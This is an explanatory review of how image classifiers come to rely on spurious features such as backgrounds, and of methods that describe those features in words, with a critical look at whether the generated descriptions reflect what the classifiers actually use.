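# Describing What an Image Classifier Responds To: Generated Text and Language-Free Audits

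## What it means to say what a classifier responds to

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "ostrich" or "freight car", and a score for every label on the list. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its labels mostly match the ones people supplied, so no programmer writes the rules that lead from photograph to label. The trained network is often very accurate, but training doesn't reveal which properties of a photograph produce its score.

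An audit tries to supply that account. The classifier under audit is the target classifier, and a feature is any property of an image that changes the target classifier's output, whether or not people have a word for it. Some audits produce English sentences, usually written by a second AI model, while others produce measurements and pictures. In both cases, a statement like "the classifier responds to water" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may be no evidence for another.

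### From pixels to a score

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network processes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple function to them (such as turning negative values into zero) and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The second-to-last layer outputs a single list of activations, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a standard network used in many of these experiments.

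In the final step, the network multiplies each activation by a weight specific to the class and adds the products to get the class score: score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈r₂₀₄₈, plus a constant. Because the score is a sum, anyone with access to the network can calculate how much each activation contributes to it. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) does this by averaging each activation over the images that a network assigned to a class and multiplying the average by the weight. This ranks the activations by importance but does not show what in the photograph makes an activation large.

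Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, aims only to lower the average error over the training photographs. This aim does not favour properties of the object over properties that happen to accompany it. If most photographs of ducks show water, then water is useful evidence for "duck". Water is then a spurious feature, meaning one that goes with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) recounts a case in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to the hospital.

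High accuracy cannot rule this out, because the same shortcut works on a test set from the same source as the training set. Singla and Feizi tested an ordinary ResNet-50 that correctly classified 95.4% of their images of drakes (male ducks) by adding mild noise to one region of the picture at a time. Noise over spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 for noise over parts of the duck, such as its head. Larger regions receive more noise, but the trend was similar when the amounts roughly matched. Accuracy on clean images was 100% for both ostriches and triumphal arches, but under heavy noise on the spurious regions it fell to near 40% for arches and almost to zero for ostriches.

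### A bird classifier that uses the background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) isolate the problem with a dataset called Waterbirds, which they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier labels each image "waterbird" or "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear on land, always a bamboo or broadleaf forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

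Bird type and background together make four groups. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training set, and 60.0% on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is the field's usual measure of reliance on a spurious feature.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's activations contain information about the bird, but the weights of the last layer let the background override that information. Their ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% when the same birds stood on plain grey. A network trained on a version of the data with no mismatched birds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the normal test set and 94% on grey. Retraining only the last layer, on data where bird and background were independent, raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% in their main experiments.

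They also noticed that the score for a composite picture is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one gull adds 2 to the waterbird score and a forest subtracts 3. The composite scores −1, and the classifier labels it a landbird. A more typical gull might add 5. The same forest would lower the score to 2, but the label would still be waterbird, so an audit that counts only changed labels would miss the forest's effect.

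### Four claims that look alike

"The classifier responds to water" can stand for any of these:

- Presence: there is water in the photograph.
- Association: photographs with water tend to get higher waterbird scores than photographs without it.
- Effect: if someone replaces the water with forest and leaves the bird alone, the waterbird score falls.
- Naming: "water" is the right word for whatever made the difference.

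Presence and association can both hold when there is no effect. Suppose another bird classifier labels every image in the Waterbirds training set correctly and ignores backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues list the sizes of the set's four groups in an order that conflicts with the dataset's construction, so the counts here follow Sagawa and colleagues: 1,057 waterbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water and 3,498 landbirds on land. The classifier answers "waterbird" for 85% of the pictures with water and for under 2% of the pictures with forest. An auditor will find water in about 95% of its highest-scoring images. Yet replacing every water background with forest would not change any score, because the scores depend only on the bird.

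The association here depends on the pool of images as much as on the classifier. It would vanish on the balanced test set, where half of each kind of bird is shown on water. This balance also makes the 60.0% figure decent evidence of a real effect, because the people who built the test set chose where to place the birds, which nobody does in ordinary photographs.

Association and effect can also differ in real classifiers. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, studied classifiers for facial attributes. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly associated in both the training labels and the classifiers' predictions. But the link almost disappeared in counterfactual images, which are realistic versions of a face altered to change one classifier's output. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" showed the reverse, with a weak association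 in labels and predictions but a strong link in the counterfactual images. Looking only at associations would have wrongly suggested a dependence between the first pair and missed one between the second.

A correlation in the training data is weaker evidence still. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, counts an attribute a as correlated with a label y when P(y | a) differs from P(y) in the training data, and treats the attributes that the trained model relies on as a subset of these, possibly a small one. Waterbirds may be an example. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) mentions, as an aside rather than a tested result, that three widely used vision models did not seem to pick up the background correlation at all. This is a reason not to assume that every classifier trained on a dataset relies on the bias planted in it.

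The name given to a feature can be wrong even when its effect is well established. Suppose the swap experiment shows that forest backgrounds lower the waterbird score. Every land background in this dataset is forest, so the feature could be land, trees, the colour green, or a texture of vertical lines. These descriptions lead to different predictions about a gull in a ploughed field, but the swap cannot distinguish them because it changed all of them at once. Singla and Feizi had a similar problem on a smaller scale with an activation whose heat map (a picture of which regions drive the activation) covered both a cougar and some wires. They needed a second picture, which exaggerated whatever raises the activation, to see that it was responding to the wires. Automatic naming has the same weakness. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), detectors trained to find a named concept in a network's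 activations often achieve high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept.

### Where words come in

An audit that produces text needs a vision-language model (VLM), which relates images to text. Audits use two kinds of VLM for different tasks.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known contrastive VLM. Its image network and text network each turn their input into a vector, a long list of numbers, in one shared space. Training on a very large collection of captioned images moved each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Given a photograph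 of a gull on a lake, "a lake" should score higher than "a forest". But CLIP can only rank phrases it is given, and the target classifier plays no part in the calculation, so a high similarity to "a lake" supports only the presence claim.

An instruction-tuned VLM takes an image and a written request, and returns free text. Typically, an image network converts the picture into vectors, which a language model processes together with the request. A user can ask such a model what twenty high-scoring images have in common and get an answer that no one had listed in advance. The answer can also be wrong about what is in the images, so even a claim that an object is present needs checking. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on pictures without the object in question, a baseline model wrongly inferred the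 object from its usual surroundings in 56–65% of cases.

The describer is the model that writes the text about the target classifier. If it receives only a set of images, its description can at best be right about those images. A faithful description must be true of the classifier itself, which requires a separate test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) criticises earlier textual descriptions of models' internal features because they typically rest on correlation and are not checked against the models' behaviour.

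Audits of image classifiers differ in when they put features into words. In a language-mediated audit, someone or something must describe a candidate feature in words before the audit can test or report it. A language-free audit finds or measures features through images, activations or scores, without using text in the measurement, though a person may name the result afterwards. Language-mediated audits can miss features that nobody thinks to describe, while a language-free audit can produce a reliable number without making clear what it measures. Because of this second risk, Cohen and colleagues call each measuring classifier by its target name, such as "mouth_slightly_open", without assuming that it tracks an open mouth.

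Many methods use language in some steps and not in others. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures the target classifier scores highly, then has a VLM write a report on the pictures. The scores involve no language, but the search and the report do. Singla and Feizi had crowd workers read a definition of each class and judge which features belonged to it, then measured the effect of noise without any text. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether each step depends on words than to sort whole methods into two groups.

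### Datasets and training methods

Carnemolla and colleagues tested their method on four datasets that are common in this literature. One of them, Waterbirds, is known to mislabel three landbird species as waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that these errors distort worst-group accuracy.

CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. In the standard task, from Sagawa and colleagues, the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and gender is the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The photographs were not made for this task, so the groups may differ in more than hair colour and gender.

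*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) presents a dataset of 108,501 images balanced across seven race groups and labelled for race, gender and age. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), crowd workers supplied the labels, a model trained on those labels checked them, and the curators re-examined faces where the two disagreed. The dataset has no planted background or hair colour, so if an audit reports a bias in a classifier trained on it, there is no built-in answer to check that report against.

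Salient ImageNet adds annotations to ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Singla and Feizi took the five most important activations for each of 232 classes from a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. For each activation, five crowd workers viewed the images where it was strongest and decided whether it picked out the main object, a separate object or the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 activations spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of 5,000 activations were spurious and that 357 classes had at least one. The procedure depends on heat maps, and Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss signals with no location in the picture, such as a person's gender.

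Audits often compare a classifier from ordinary training with one from group-robust training. The usual group-robust method is GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the average error of the worst-performing group and so needs a group label for every training image. Sagawa and colleagues found that it helps reliably only with measures that stop the network from fitting its training set perfectly. With a strong penalty on large weights, it reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The two kinds of training may differ less inside the network than these figures suggest. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from group-robust methods once the last layer was retrained on balanced data.

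In another experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was still 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training. A repair can work even when it names the wrong attribute, so a successful repair is poor evidence that the attribute was named correctly.

Ranking training methods by worst-group accuracy can give different results on different benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results across datasets and found that the method with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was second-worst on another benchmark, NICO++. The measure also depends on which groups someone chose, so a classifier can score well while relying on a feature that wasn't used to define them.

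## Translating a classifier's internal features into words

To describe a particular classifier, a method can generate text from that classifier's own activations. A caption of the photograph would be the same whichever classifier someone was auditing. If the network discarded the colour of a bird's legs before its last layers, a description written only from those layers' activations should not be able to mention leg colour.

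This assumption can fail in two ways. The description may contain words that fit the photograph but match nothing in the activations. It may also contain words that match part of the activations well, but the final layer gives that part no weight in the class score.

### TExplain: sampling sentences from activations

Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2023), in *TExplain*, connected an image classifier to a language model. Both were frozen, meaning that training did not change their numbers. The classifier was a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and computes a vector for each one. The only part they trained was a small translator network between the two:

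1. The classifier turns a photograph into 577 vectors, one for each of 576 patches and one extra.
2. The translator converts these vectors into an input that the language model accepts.
3. During training, the language model produces a sentence from that input, and the training procedure adjusts the translator to bring the sentence closer to the photograph's real caption. This took 14 million image-caption pairs.
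4. To explain a new photograph, the language model generates 1,000 different sentences from the translated activations.
5. The method drops the rare words and draws the rest as a word cloud, with frequent words larger. For a whole class, it pools the sentences from all the images.

On ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories, "water" was more prominent than "fish" in the word cloud for fish, and "tree" and "branch" were prominent for birds. Taghanaki and colleagues then used images in which pieces of the background covered the object. In their examples, the classifier still predicted kinds of bird when the bird was hidden. These predictions, rather than the words, are evidence that backgrounds affect the classifier. The words only suggested which part of the background mattered, and the experiment did not test this by removing the branches alone.

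On Waterbirds, "water" was much stronger than "bird" in the word cloud for the training images of waterbirds. In the test set the two were more balanced, and "grass", "tree" and "branch" also appeared. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the differences between the word clouds came from what the photographs contained.

Two further checks have a similar weakness. In one, human raters counted how many of the top ten words matched the photograph, which tests only whether the words describe things present in it. The other applied the method to the internal vectors of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and compared the resulting text with ordinary captions of the finished images. The two sets of text were similar across 26 categories, with a cosine similarity of 0.845. But a vector from which a generator can draw a whole picture must contain nearly everything in the picture, so this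 check shows that the method can read out what is there but does not show that it leaves out what a classifier discarded.

Keeping only frequent words removes those that turn up by chance in a few sentences, but it doesn't solve this. Captions of lakes often mention boats, so a translator trained on captions may produce "boat" in most of its sentences about any lake. Taghanaki and colleagues recommend more checks that the language model's biases don't end up in the explanation.

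TExplain also does not use the classifier's final layer. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only that layer on Waterbirds, which left all the earlier activations unchanged but made the network depend far less on the background. Apart from sampling noise, TExplain would give the same word clouds before and after this retraining.

Taghanaki and colleagues also used the words to repair a Waterbirds classifier. They selected training images whose top word was not "bird" (29% of the set in their text, 26% in their table), masked the region that matched the word, and fine-tuned the classifier on the masked images. Over three runs, the worst-group accuracy they report rose from 89.79% to 95.63%, with spreads of 8.13 and 2.55 points. MaskTune, an earlier method that masks every training image and uses no words, reached 95.20%. Another subgroup scored lower than the one labelled "worst-group" after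 the repair, averaging 94.06%, against 93.62% with MaskTune. Their method beat MaskTune by less than half a point on both subgroups, so the main benefit of the words was that fewer images needed masking.

### A classifier as a weighted sum of words

Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, avoided the caption-trained translator by building the classifier inside CLIP's shared space. They passed medical images through CLIP's frozen image network and trained a linear classifier on the resulting vectors. Its score for an image with vector x is w · x, where w is the list of learned weights. Because word vectors live in the same space, it makes sense to ask which mixture of them comes closest to w:

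w ≈ β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + β₁₄t₁₄

Here each t is the CLIP vector of a word, and a linear regression finds the word weights β. Taking the dot product of both sides with x gives

w · x ≈ β₁(t₁ · x) + β₂(t₂ · x) + … + β₁₄(t₁₄ · x)

Each word therefore contributes its weight multiplied by its match with the image.

In an invented example, a positive score means "malignant" and the list has three words: "coarse" with a weight of 4, "round" with −3 and "dark" with 1. A photograph of a skin lesion has dot products of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25 with these words. The word-based score is 1.20 − 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85, which indicates malignant, mostly because of "coarse". If the classifier's actual score is 3, the three words leave over two-thirds of it unexplained.

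The real list had 14 general adjectives, chosen from ChatGPT's suggestions. One classifier separated malignant from benign breast masses with 64.4% accuracy, and another did the same for skin lesions with 76.5%. The top words for malignant breast masses were "asymmetric" and "large", and those for benign ones were "round" and "symmetric", which agrees with clinical knowledge. But in the skin task, "asymmetric" counted moderately towards benign, although asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma.

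The cosine similarity between the classifier's real weights and the word-based ones was only 0.11 for the breast task and 0.10 for the skin task. In a least-squares fit, the square of this number is the share of the weight vector's squared length that the words account for, which here is about 1%. The adjectives did no better than random directions would. CLIP's usual image transformers use 512 or 768 dimensions, where 14 random directions would typically reach a cosine of about 0.17 or 0.14. The cosine may understate the match because it also counts directions in which the images hardly differ, so the two sets of scores could agree better than the two sets of weights. Still, a plausible ranking of 14 words is weak evidence that they describe the classifier.

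Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the words were useful to people. Twelve people without medical training classified skin lesions with 52.2% accuracy, then with 62.0% after seeing the top three words for each label (p = 0.02). On breast masses, readers' accuracy stayed at chance. Practice could explain part of the gain, though accuracy hardly changed within each session. A word that describes real melanomas would help readers whether or not the classifier used it, so the study is better evidence about the disease than about the classifier.

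The method was more convincing as a check for a suspected shortcut. Doctors often mark suspicious lesions with ink, so Agarwal and colleagues added "marker" to the list of words. It received a weight of 0.11 towards malignant, similar to the other top words. Among the images that best matched "marker", 45% were malignant, compared with 32% of the rest. Some of these images showed ruler markings instead of ink, so the name is only partly right. The check also depended on someone already suspecting ink.

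### Sentences in place of photographs

If a classifier takes CLIP image vectors as input, an auditor can also feed it the CLIP vector of a sentence. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, used this to test classifiers on situations for which they had no photographs. To measure how the ocean affected the waterbird score, for example, they compared the scores for sentences like "a photo of a gull on the ocean" with the scores for the same sentences without the ocean.

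It is not obvious that this should work, because CLIP places images and texts in separate clusters, even when they match. Call the difference between an image vector x and its caption's vector y the gap, g = x − y. A linear classifier's score for the image is then w · x = w · y + w · g. The sentence and the photograph get the same score if w · g is zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained with a squared-error loss and a penalty on large weights satisfies this when:

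- the gap is the same vector for every image-caption pair;
- the gap is at right angles to the directions in which images differ from one another;
- the image vectors average to zero once the gap direction is removed.

On COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions, the gaps averaged by class pointed almost the same way, with a mean cosine of 0.94 to the overall gap, but for individual pairs the mean cosine was only 0.70. It is therefore much safer to assume the condition for averages over many sentences than for any one sentence. Consistent with this, the rank correlation on FairFace between accuracy predicted from text and accuracy on real images was 0.08 with one plain sentence per subgroup. It rose to 0.56 with the classifier's probabilities and several better-worded sentences.

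The table compares the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues predicted from sentences with the accuracy they measured on images. The shapes come from dSpritesV, where the team trained the classifier only on orange triangles and green squares.

| Subgroup | Predicted from sentences | Measured on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbird on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangle | 16.4% | 6.2% |
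| Orange square | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangle | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangle | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The sentences revealed the serious failures in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues also count pink triangles as a correctly identified failure because the training set contained none. But the classifier got 98.6% of the actual pink triangles right, so this was a false alarm.

This approach comes closer than a word cloud to showing what affects the prediction, because it changes one part of a sentence and keeps the rest fixed. Adding "ocean" raised the predicted probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 on average, and adding "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19. Because the changes are made to text, the results apply to photographs only to the extent that the gap conditions hold. Zhang and colleagues add that texture and orientation are hard to test this way because they are hard to put into words.

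### Classifiers built without CLIP

Most classifiers do not use CLIP vectors, so they cannot take sentences directly. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains an adapter, a small network that predicts the target classifier's activations for an image from CLIP's vector for that image. Training requires images but no labels. A sentence can then pass through CLIP's text network, the adapter and the classifier's own final layer. Unlike with TExplain, a change to that final layer would affect the output.

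The adapter adds error, which Jiang and colleagues measured by comparing the accuracy on sentences with the real classifier's accuracy on photographs for each group. With the best adapter for each dataset, the average difference was 5.2 points on Waterbirds, 3.6 on CelebA and 17.6 on NICO++, a benchmark of animals, plants and other objects in different settings. With a purely linear adapter, the differences were 29 to 65 points.

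Their method recovered some known biases. For blond hair in CelebA, the words linked to errors included "man" and "beard", but also "blue" and "grin". Some other words made no sense and had to be filtered out by hand. When Jiang and colleagues retrieved the real photographs closest to each flagged word, accuracy was low for many of the words but not all.

The map can also run the other way, from the classifier into CLIP. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) found that a single linear layer does this surprisingly well for a range of networks. Images could be classified by comparing their translated vectors with class names, sometimes more accurately than with CLIP itself. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the linear adapters' poor results, because those adapters mapped in the opposite direction and into classifiers fine-tuned on narrow tasks.

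But the linear layer has the same weakness as TExplain's translator. It is trained to match CLIP's vector for the whole image, so training rewards it for predicting anything in the image that tends to accompany what the classifier kept. Good alignment with CLIP therefore does not show that each recovered word describes something encoded in the classifier's features.

### Naming single neurons

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, was an early use of CLIP to name a classifier's individual neurons. CLIP scores every image in a pool against every word on a list. The method then gives each neuron the word whose scores across the pool best match the neuron's activations. Because this match is an association, the name can change if the pool or the list changes.

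*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes a method that explains a prediction using the ten neurons that contributed most to it. The method labels each neuron with a phrase based on the images that activate it most, and notes where in the photograph it was active. GPT-4 then writes this up as a paragraph.

To check the paragraphs, annotators read them and picked up to five neurons from a list of labelled neurons. Switching off those neurons changed the predicted class in 66% of cases, compared with about 20% when annotators worked from the text of two captioning-style methods. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter, but little evidence that their labels are accurate, because the paragraphs and the list used the same labels. If someone had shuffled the labels among the neurons beforehand,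 annotators could still have matched the paragraphs to the list and picked the same neurons.

### Whether the words move the score

Work since 2025 has tried to make the translation reflect the classifier's final decision. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of a cat photograph for which Text-To-Concept returned "cushions". The paper's method, TEXTER, finds the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction and synthesises an image that excites them. It then translates that image's activations instead of the photograph's. For the cat photograph, TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

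A ResNet-50 gave 92% of the synthetic images the same label it had predicted for the originals. A ViT did so for only 11%, but this rose to 99% when an extra network split its activations into units that are easier to separate. However, Yamauchi and colleagues' main comparison favours TEXTER, because it scores every method's phrases by their similarity to TEXTER's own synthetic images.

A more direct test came from the same researchers about five months later. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, ask whether moving the activations towards a phrase raises the class score. Their method, FaithTrace, uses the linear map into CLIP to find the direction v in which a small step brings the translated activations closest to the phrase. With z for the activations, g for the class score and ε for a small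 step size, the influence of the phrase is

influence = g(z + εv) − g(z)

When the final layer is a weighted sum, this simplifies to ε(w · v), where w holds the weights for the class. A phrase gets credit only if its direction agrees with the weights the classifier uses.

Yamauchi and colleagues ran the test on five classifiers, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs each. Moving towards the top phrase from Text-To-Concept lowered the class score in 35–49% of cases, even though that phrase matched the activations best and was supposed to explain the prediction. For TEXTER the figure was 25–31% on four classifiers and 63% on the fifth. FaithTrace's phrases lowered the score in at most about 4% of cases, but FaithTrace chooses phrases by the same quantity the test measures, so this result is not independent evidence that it works.

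Another result suggests caution about the test itself. Phrases picked at random from the candidates lowered the score in 62–86% of cases, even though language models had written them to describe the predicted class. Many of the phrases may name properties that the classifiers don't use. Another possible explanation is that CLIP keeps texts and images in separate clusters, so a step towards any phrase may also be a step away from ordinary images, which could lower the score by itself.

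The direction also depends on the map into CLIP. If the map is wrong, a direction can raise the score in the test but have the wrong name. Yamauchi and colleagues checked a few directions by synthesising images after a large step along each, and the step for "vibrant blue plumage" did produce blue, feathery patterns. They also applied FaithTrace to a photograph of a jay that a classifier had labelled a little blue heron. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", and most training images of that heron show wetlands. The background is therefore a plausible cause of the error, but they did not change it to see whether the label changed.

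### When no word on the list fits

Nearly all these methods choose the closest entry from a fixed list, so they always return an answer, even when the match is poor. Yamauchi and colleagues show a television screen for which Text-To-Concept returned "ambient light sensor", "swivel base" and "reclining feature". One of the methods FaithTrace was meant to improve on produced "distinctive chirping sound" for a bee-eater, a kind of bird, although a photograph cannot show sound.

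A longer list of candidate phrases helps only if it contains the right ones. TEXTER and FaithTrace use 130 phrases per prediction. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name, and a VLM that sees the photograph writes the other 30. Phrases based on a class name mostly describe what the class should look like, so a description of an unexpected shortcut has to come from the VLM's 30. FaithTrace can reject phrases that lower the score. But Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that its list may not contain the feature behind a prediction. In that case, the best remaining phrase may still have a positive score.

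TExplain has no fixed list, but its translator was trained on captions, so properties that people rarely mention in captions are unlikely to appear in the word cloud.

Jiang and colleagues compared sources of candidate words on NICO++, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how well the flagged words picked out the subgroups with known biases. With 100 candidates, common words from Wikipedia scored 0.56 and words from a language model scored 0.53. Words from captions of the actual images scored 0.70, and they also did best with lists of 50, 200 and 400 words. However, captioning requires the images, which the text-only approach was designed to avoid using.

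## Describing the images a classifier scores highly or gets wrong

The most common way to describe a classifier in words is to caption photographs chosen by its outputs. The auditor runs the target classifier on a dataset, picks the images it scores highest or gets wrong, has a VLM caption them, and extracts what the captions have in common. The simplest version needs only the classifier's labels or scores, so it works even when only the developer can read the activations.

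The describer is given only photographs, so any information in its text about the classifier must come from how those photographs were selected. Most of the methods below therefore compare the selected images with other images.

### Phrases for single neurons

An early form of the pipeline described one neuron at a time. MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), starts from the image regions where a neuron is most active. A captioning model trained on people's descriptions of such regions then supplies candidate phrases. MILAN picks the phrase d with the highest pointwise mutual information with the set of regions E:

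PMI(d, E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term measures how likely the phrase is as a description of these regions, and the second measures how likely it is as a description of any regions. In an invented example, "animals" has a probability of 0.20 for these regions and 0.10 in general, a ratio of 2. "Dogs' noses" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001, a ratio of 50. MILAN would output "dogs' noses", even though "animals" is the more likely description of these regions, because "animals" would also fit many other neurons.

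MILAN's phrases agreed well with what people wrote about the same image regions, which is evidence that the phrases describe those regions accurately. Hernandez and colleagues also experimented on the network itself. They trained a classifier on images containing written text that gave away the label, then switched off neurons whose descriptions mentioned text. The classifier became more accurate on images where the text was misleading, which is evidence that those neurons helped it use the text as a shortcut and that the descriptions were good enough to find them. But a description based on a neuron's strongest responses leaves out its weaker ones, and it doesn't show how much the neuron contributes to any class score.

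### Keywords from misclassified images

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, moved from neurons to the classifier's mistakes. Their method, Bias-to-Text (B2T), works on one class at a time. For the waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset, it goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the 1,199 validation images and collect the waterbirds that it labels as landbirds.
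2. Caption these images with ClipCap, a captioning model built on CLIP.
3. Extract up to 20 keywords of at most three words each from the captions. The list for waterbirds includes "forest", "branch" and "species".
4. Use CLIP to score each keyword a by how much better it fits the wrong images than the correct ones:

score(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

Here sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and the images in the group. For example, if the similarity for "forest" averaged 0.221 for the misclassified waterbirds and 0.200 for the correctly classified ones (invented numbers), the difference would be 0.021. The published score for "forest" is 2.12, so the published scores are presumably these differences multiplied by 100. Accuracy was 61.5% for the "forest" subgroup, compared with about 75% for all waterbirds. The caption keyword "species" fits both groups about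 equally well, with a score of −0.05 and a subgroup accuracy of 74.2%, so B2T discards it.

The table shows some of the keywords for two other classes.

| Class and overall accuracy | Keyword | Score | Accuracy for the keyword's subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, 86.0% | man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
| Blond, 86.0% | player | 0.42 | 27.8% |
| Blond, 86.0% | actress | −1.28 | 83.3% |
| Landbird, about 90% | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% |
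| Landbird, about 90% | surfer | 2.73 | 55.6% |
| Landbird, about 90% | species in flight | −0.92 | 44.4% |
| Landbird, about 90% | bird | −1.64 | 93.8% |

B2T recovers the known biases in both datasets. However, its score is a poor measure of how badly the classifier does on a subgroup. Accuracy was lower for "player" than for "man", yet "player" scored only about a third as much. "Species in flight" had the same accuracy as "ocean" but a negative score, so B2T would drop it. Some of these subgroups may be very small, which would make their accuracies unreliable.

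Kim and colleagues defend the score by reporting that, across the waterbird keywords, it has a correlation of −0.95 with a second measure of subgroup accuracy. This measure is in effect the chance that a random correctly classified image is closer to the keyword in CLIP's space than a random misclassified one. Both compare the same similarities for the same two groups of images, so a strong correlation was almost guaranteed.

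Running B2T on two classifiers with the same photographs gives better evidence that its output depends on the classifier as well as on the photographs. For a classifier with ordinary training, the keywords included "man" for blond hair and "bamboo forest" for waterbirds, but neither appeared for a classifier trained with GroupDRO. The score for "seagull" among landbirds fell from 3.10 to 1.85, while the score for "forest" fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 1.97 (these scores differ slightly from the ones above).

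"Seagull" is an odd keyword for landbirds, because gulls count as waterbirds in this dataset. The captioner probably inferred a gull from the sea behind some other bird, the same shortcut that misled the classifier. The keyword "cave" is similarly odd in Dollar Street, a collection of household objects photographed in countries with different incomes. An ImageNet classifier got 60.7% of the wardrobes right overall but none in the "cave" subgroup. One photograph in that subgroup shows a wardrobe in a Tanzanian home, and its caption was "the cave is full of surprises". Kim and colleagues interpret "cave" as a sign of dark surroundings. The keyword led to a real group of failures, but a person had to work out what the photographs showed.

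The captions can be useless for images other than everyday photographs. ClipCap described chest X-rays with phrases like "broken nose", and Kim and colleagues conclude that such domains need a specialised captioner.

Models that share training with the classifier may also share its mistakes. In the ImageNet experiment, the target classifier was a CLIP model, and both the captioner and the scorer were built on CLIP. One keyword for the misclassified ant photographs was "bee". Some of those photographs may contain bees, but the captioner may also have mistaken ants for bees, as the classifier did.

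### Tying the keywords more closely to the classifier

A caption covers the whole photograph, including parts that had no influence on the classifier. *ViG-Bias* (2024) adds a visual explanation before the captioning step so that the captioner focuses on the regions that mattered to the prediction. This should remove some irrelevant keywords if the explanation identifies the right regions.

Another option is to drop the CLIP score and use the classifier's accuracy directly. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, extract nouns and adjectives from captions of the training images. For each word and class, they compare the classifier's accuracy on images with the word in the caption and on images without it:

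spuriousness = tanh | log(accuracy with ÷ accuracy without) |

If a classifier gets 90% of cows right when the caption mentions grass and 45% when it does not, the ratio is 2 and the spuriousness is 0.6. Equal accuracies give a spuriousness of 0. The measure takes an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether grass helps or hurts. It also depends on the classifier making mistakes, and a network that fits its training images almost perfectly makes few mistakes on those images.

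Zheng and colleagues accept that some words will be wrong, and give the example of a captioner that describes a lemon on a tree as a yellow bird. If it does so consistently, "yellow bird" still identifies a usable group of images. That is enough for their purpose of retraining the classifier, but the description would be misleading in an audit report.

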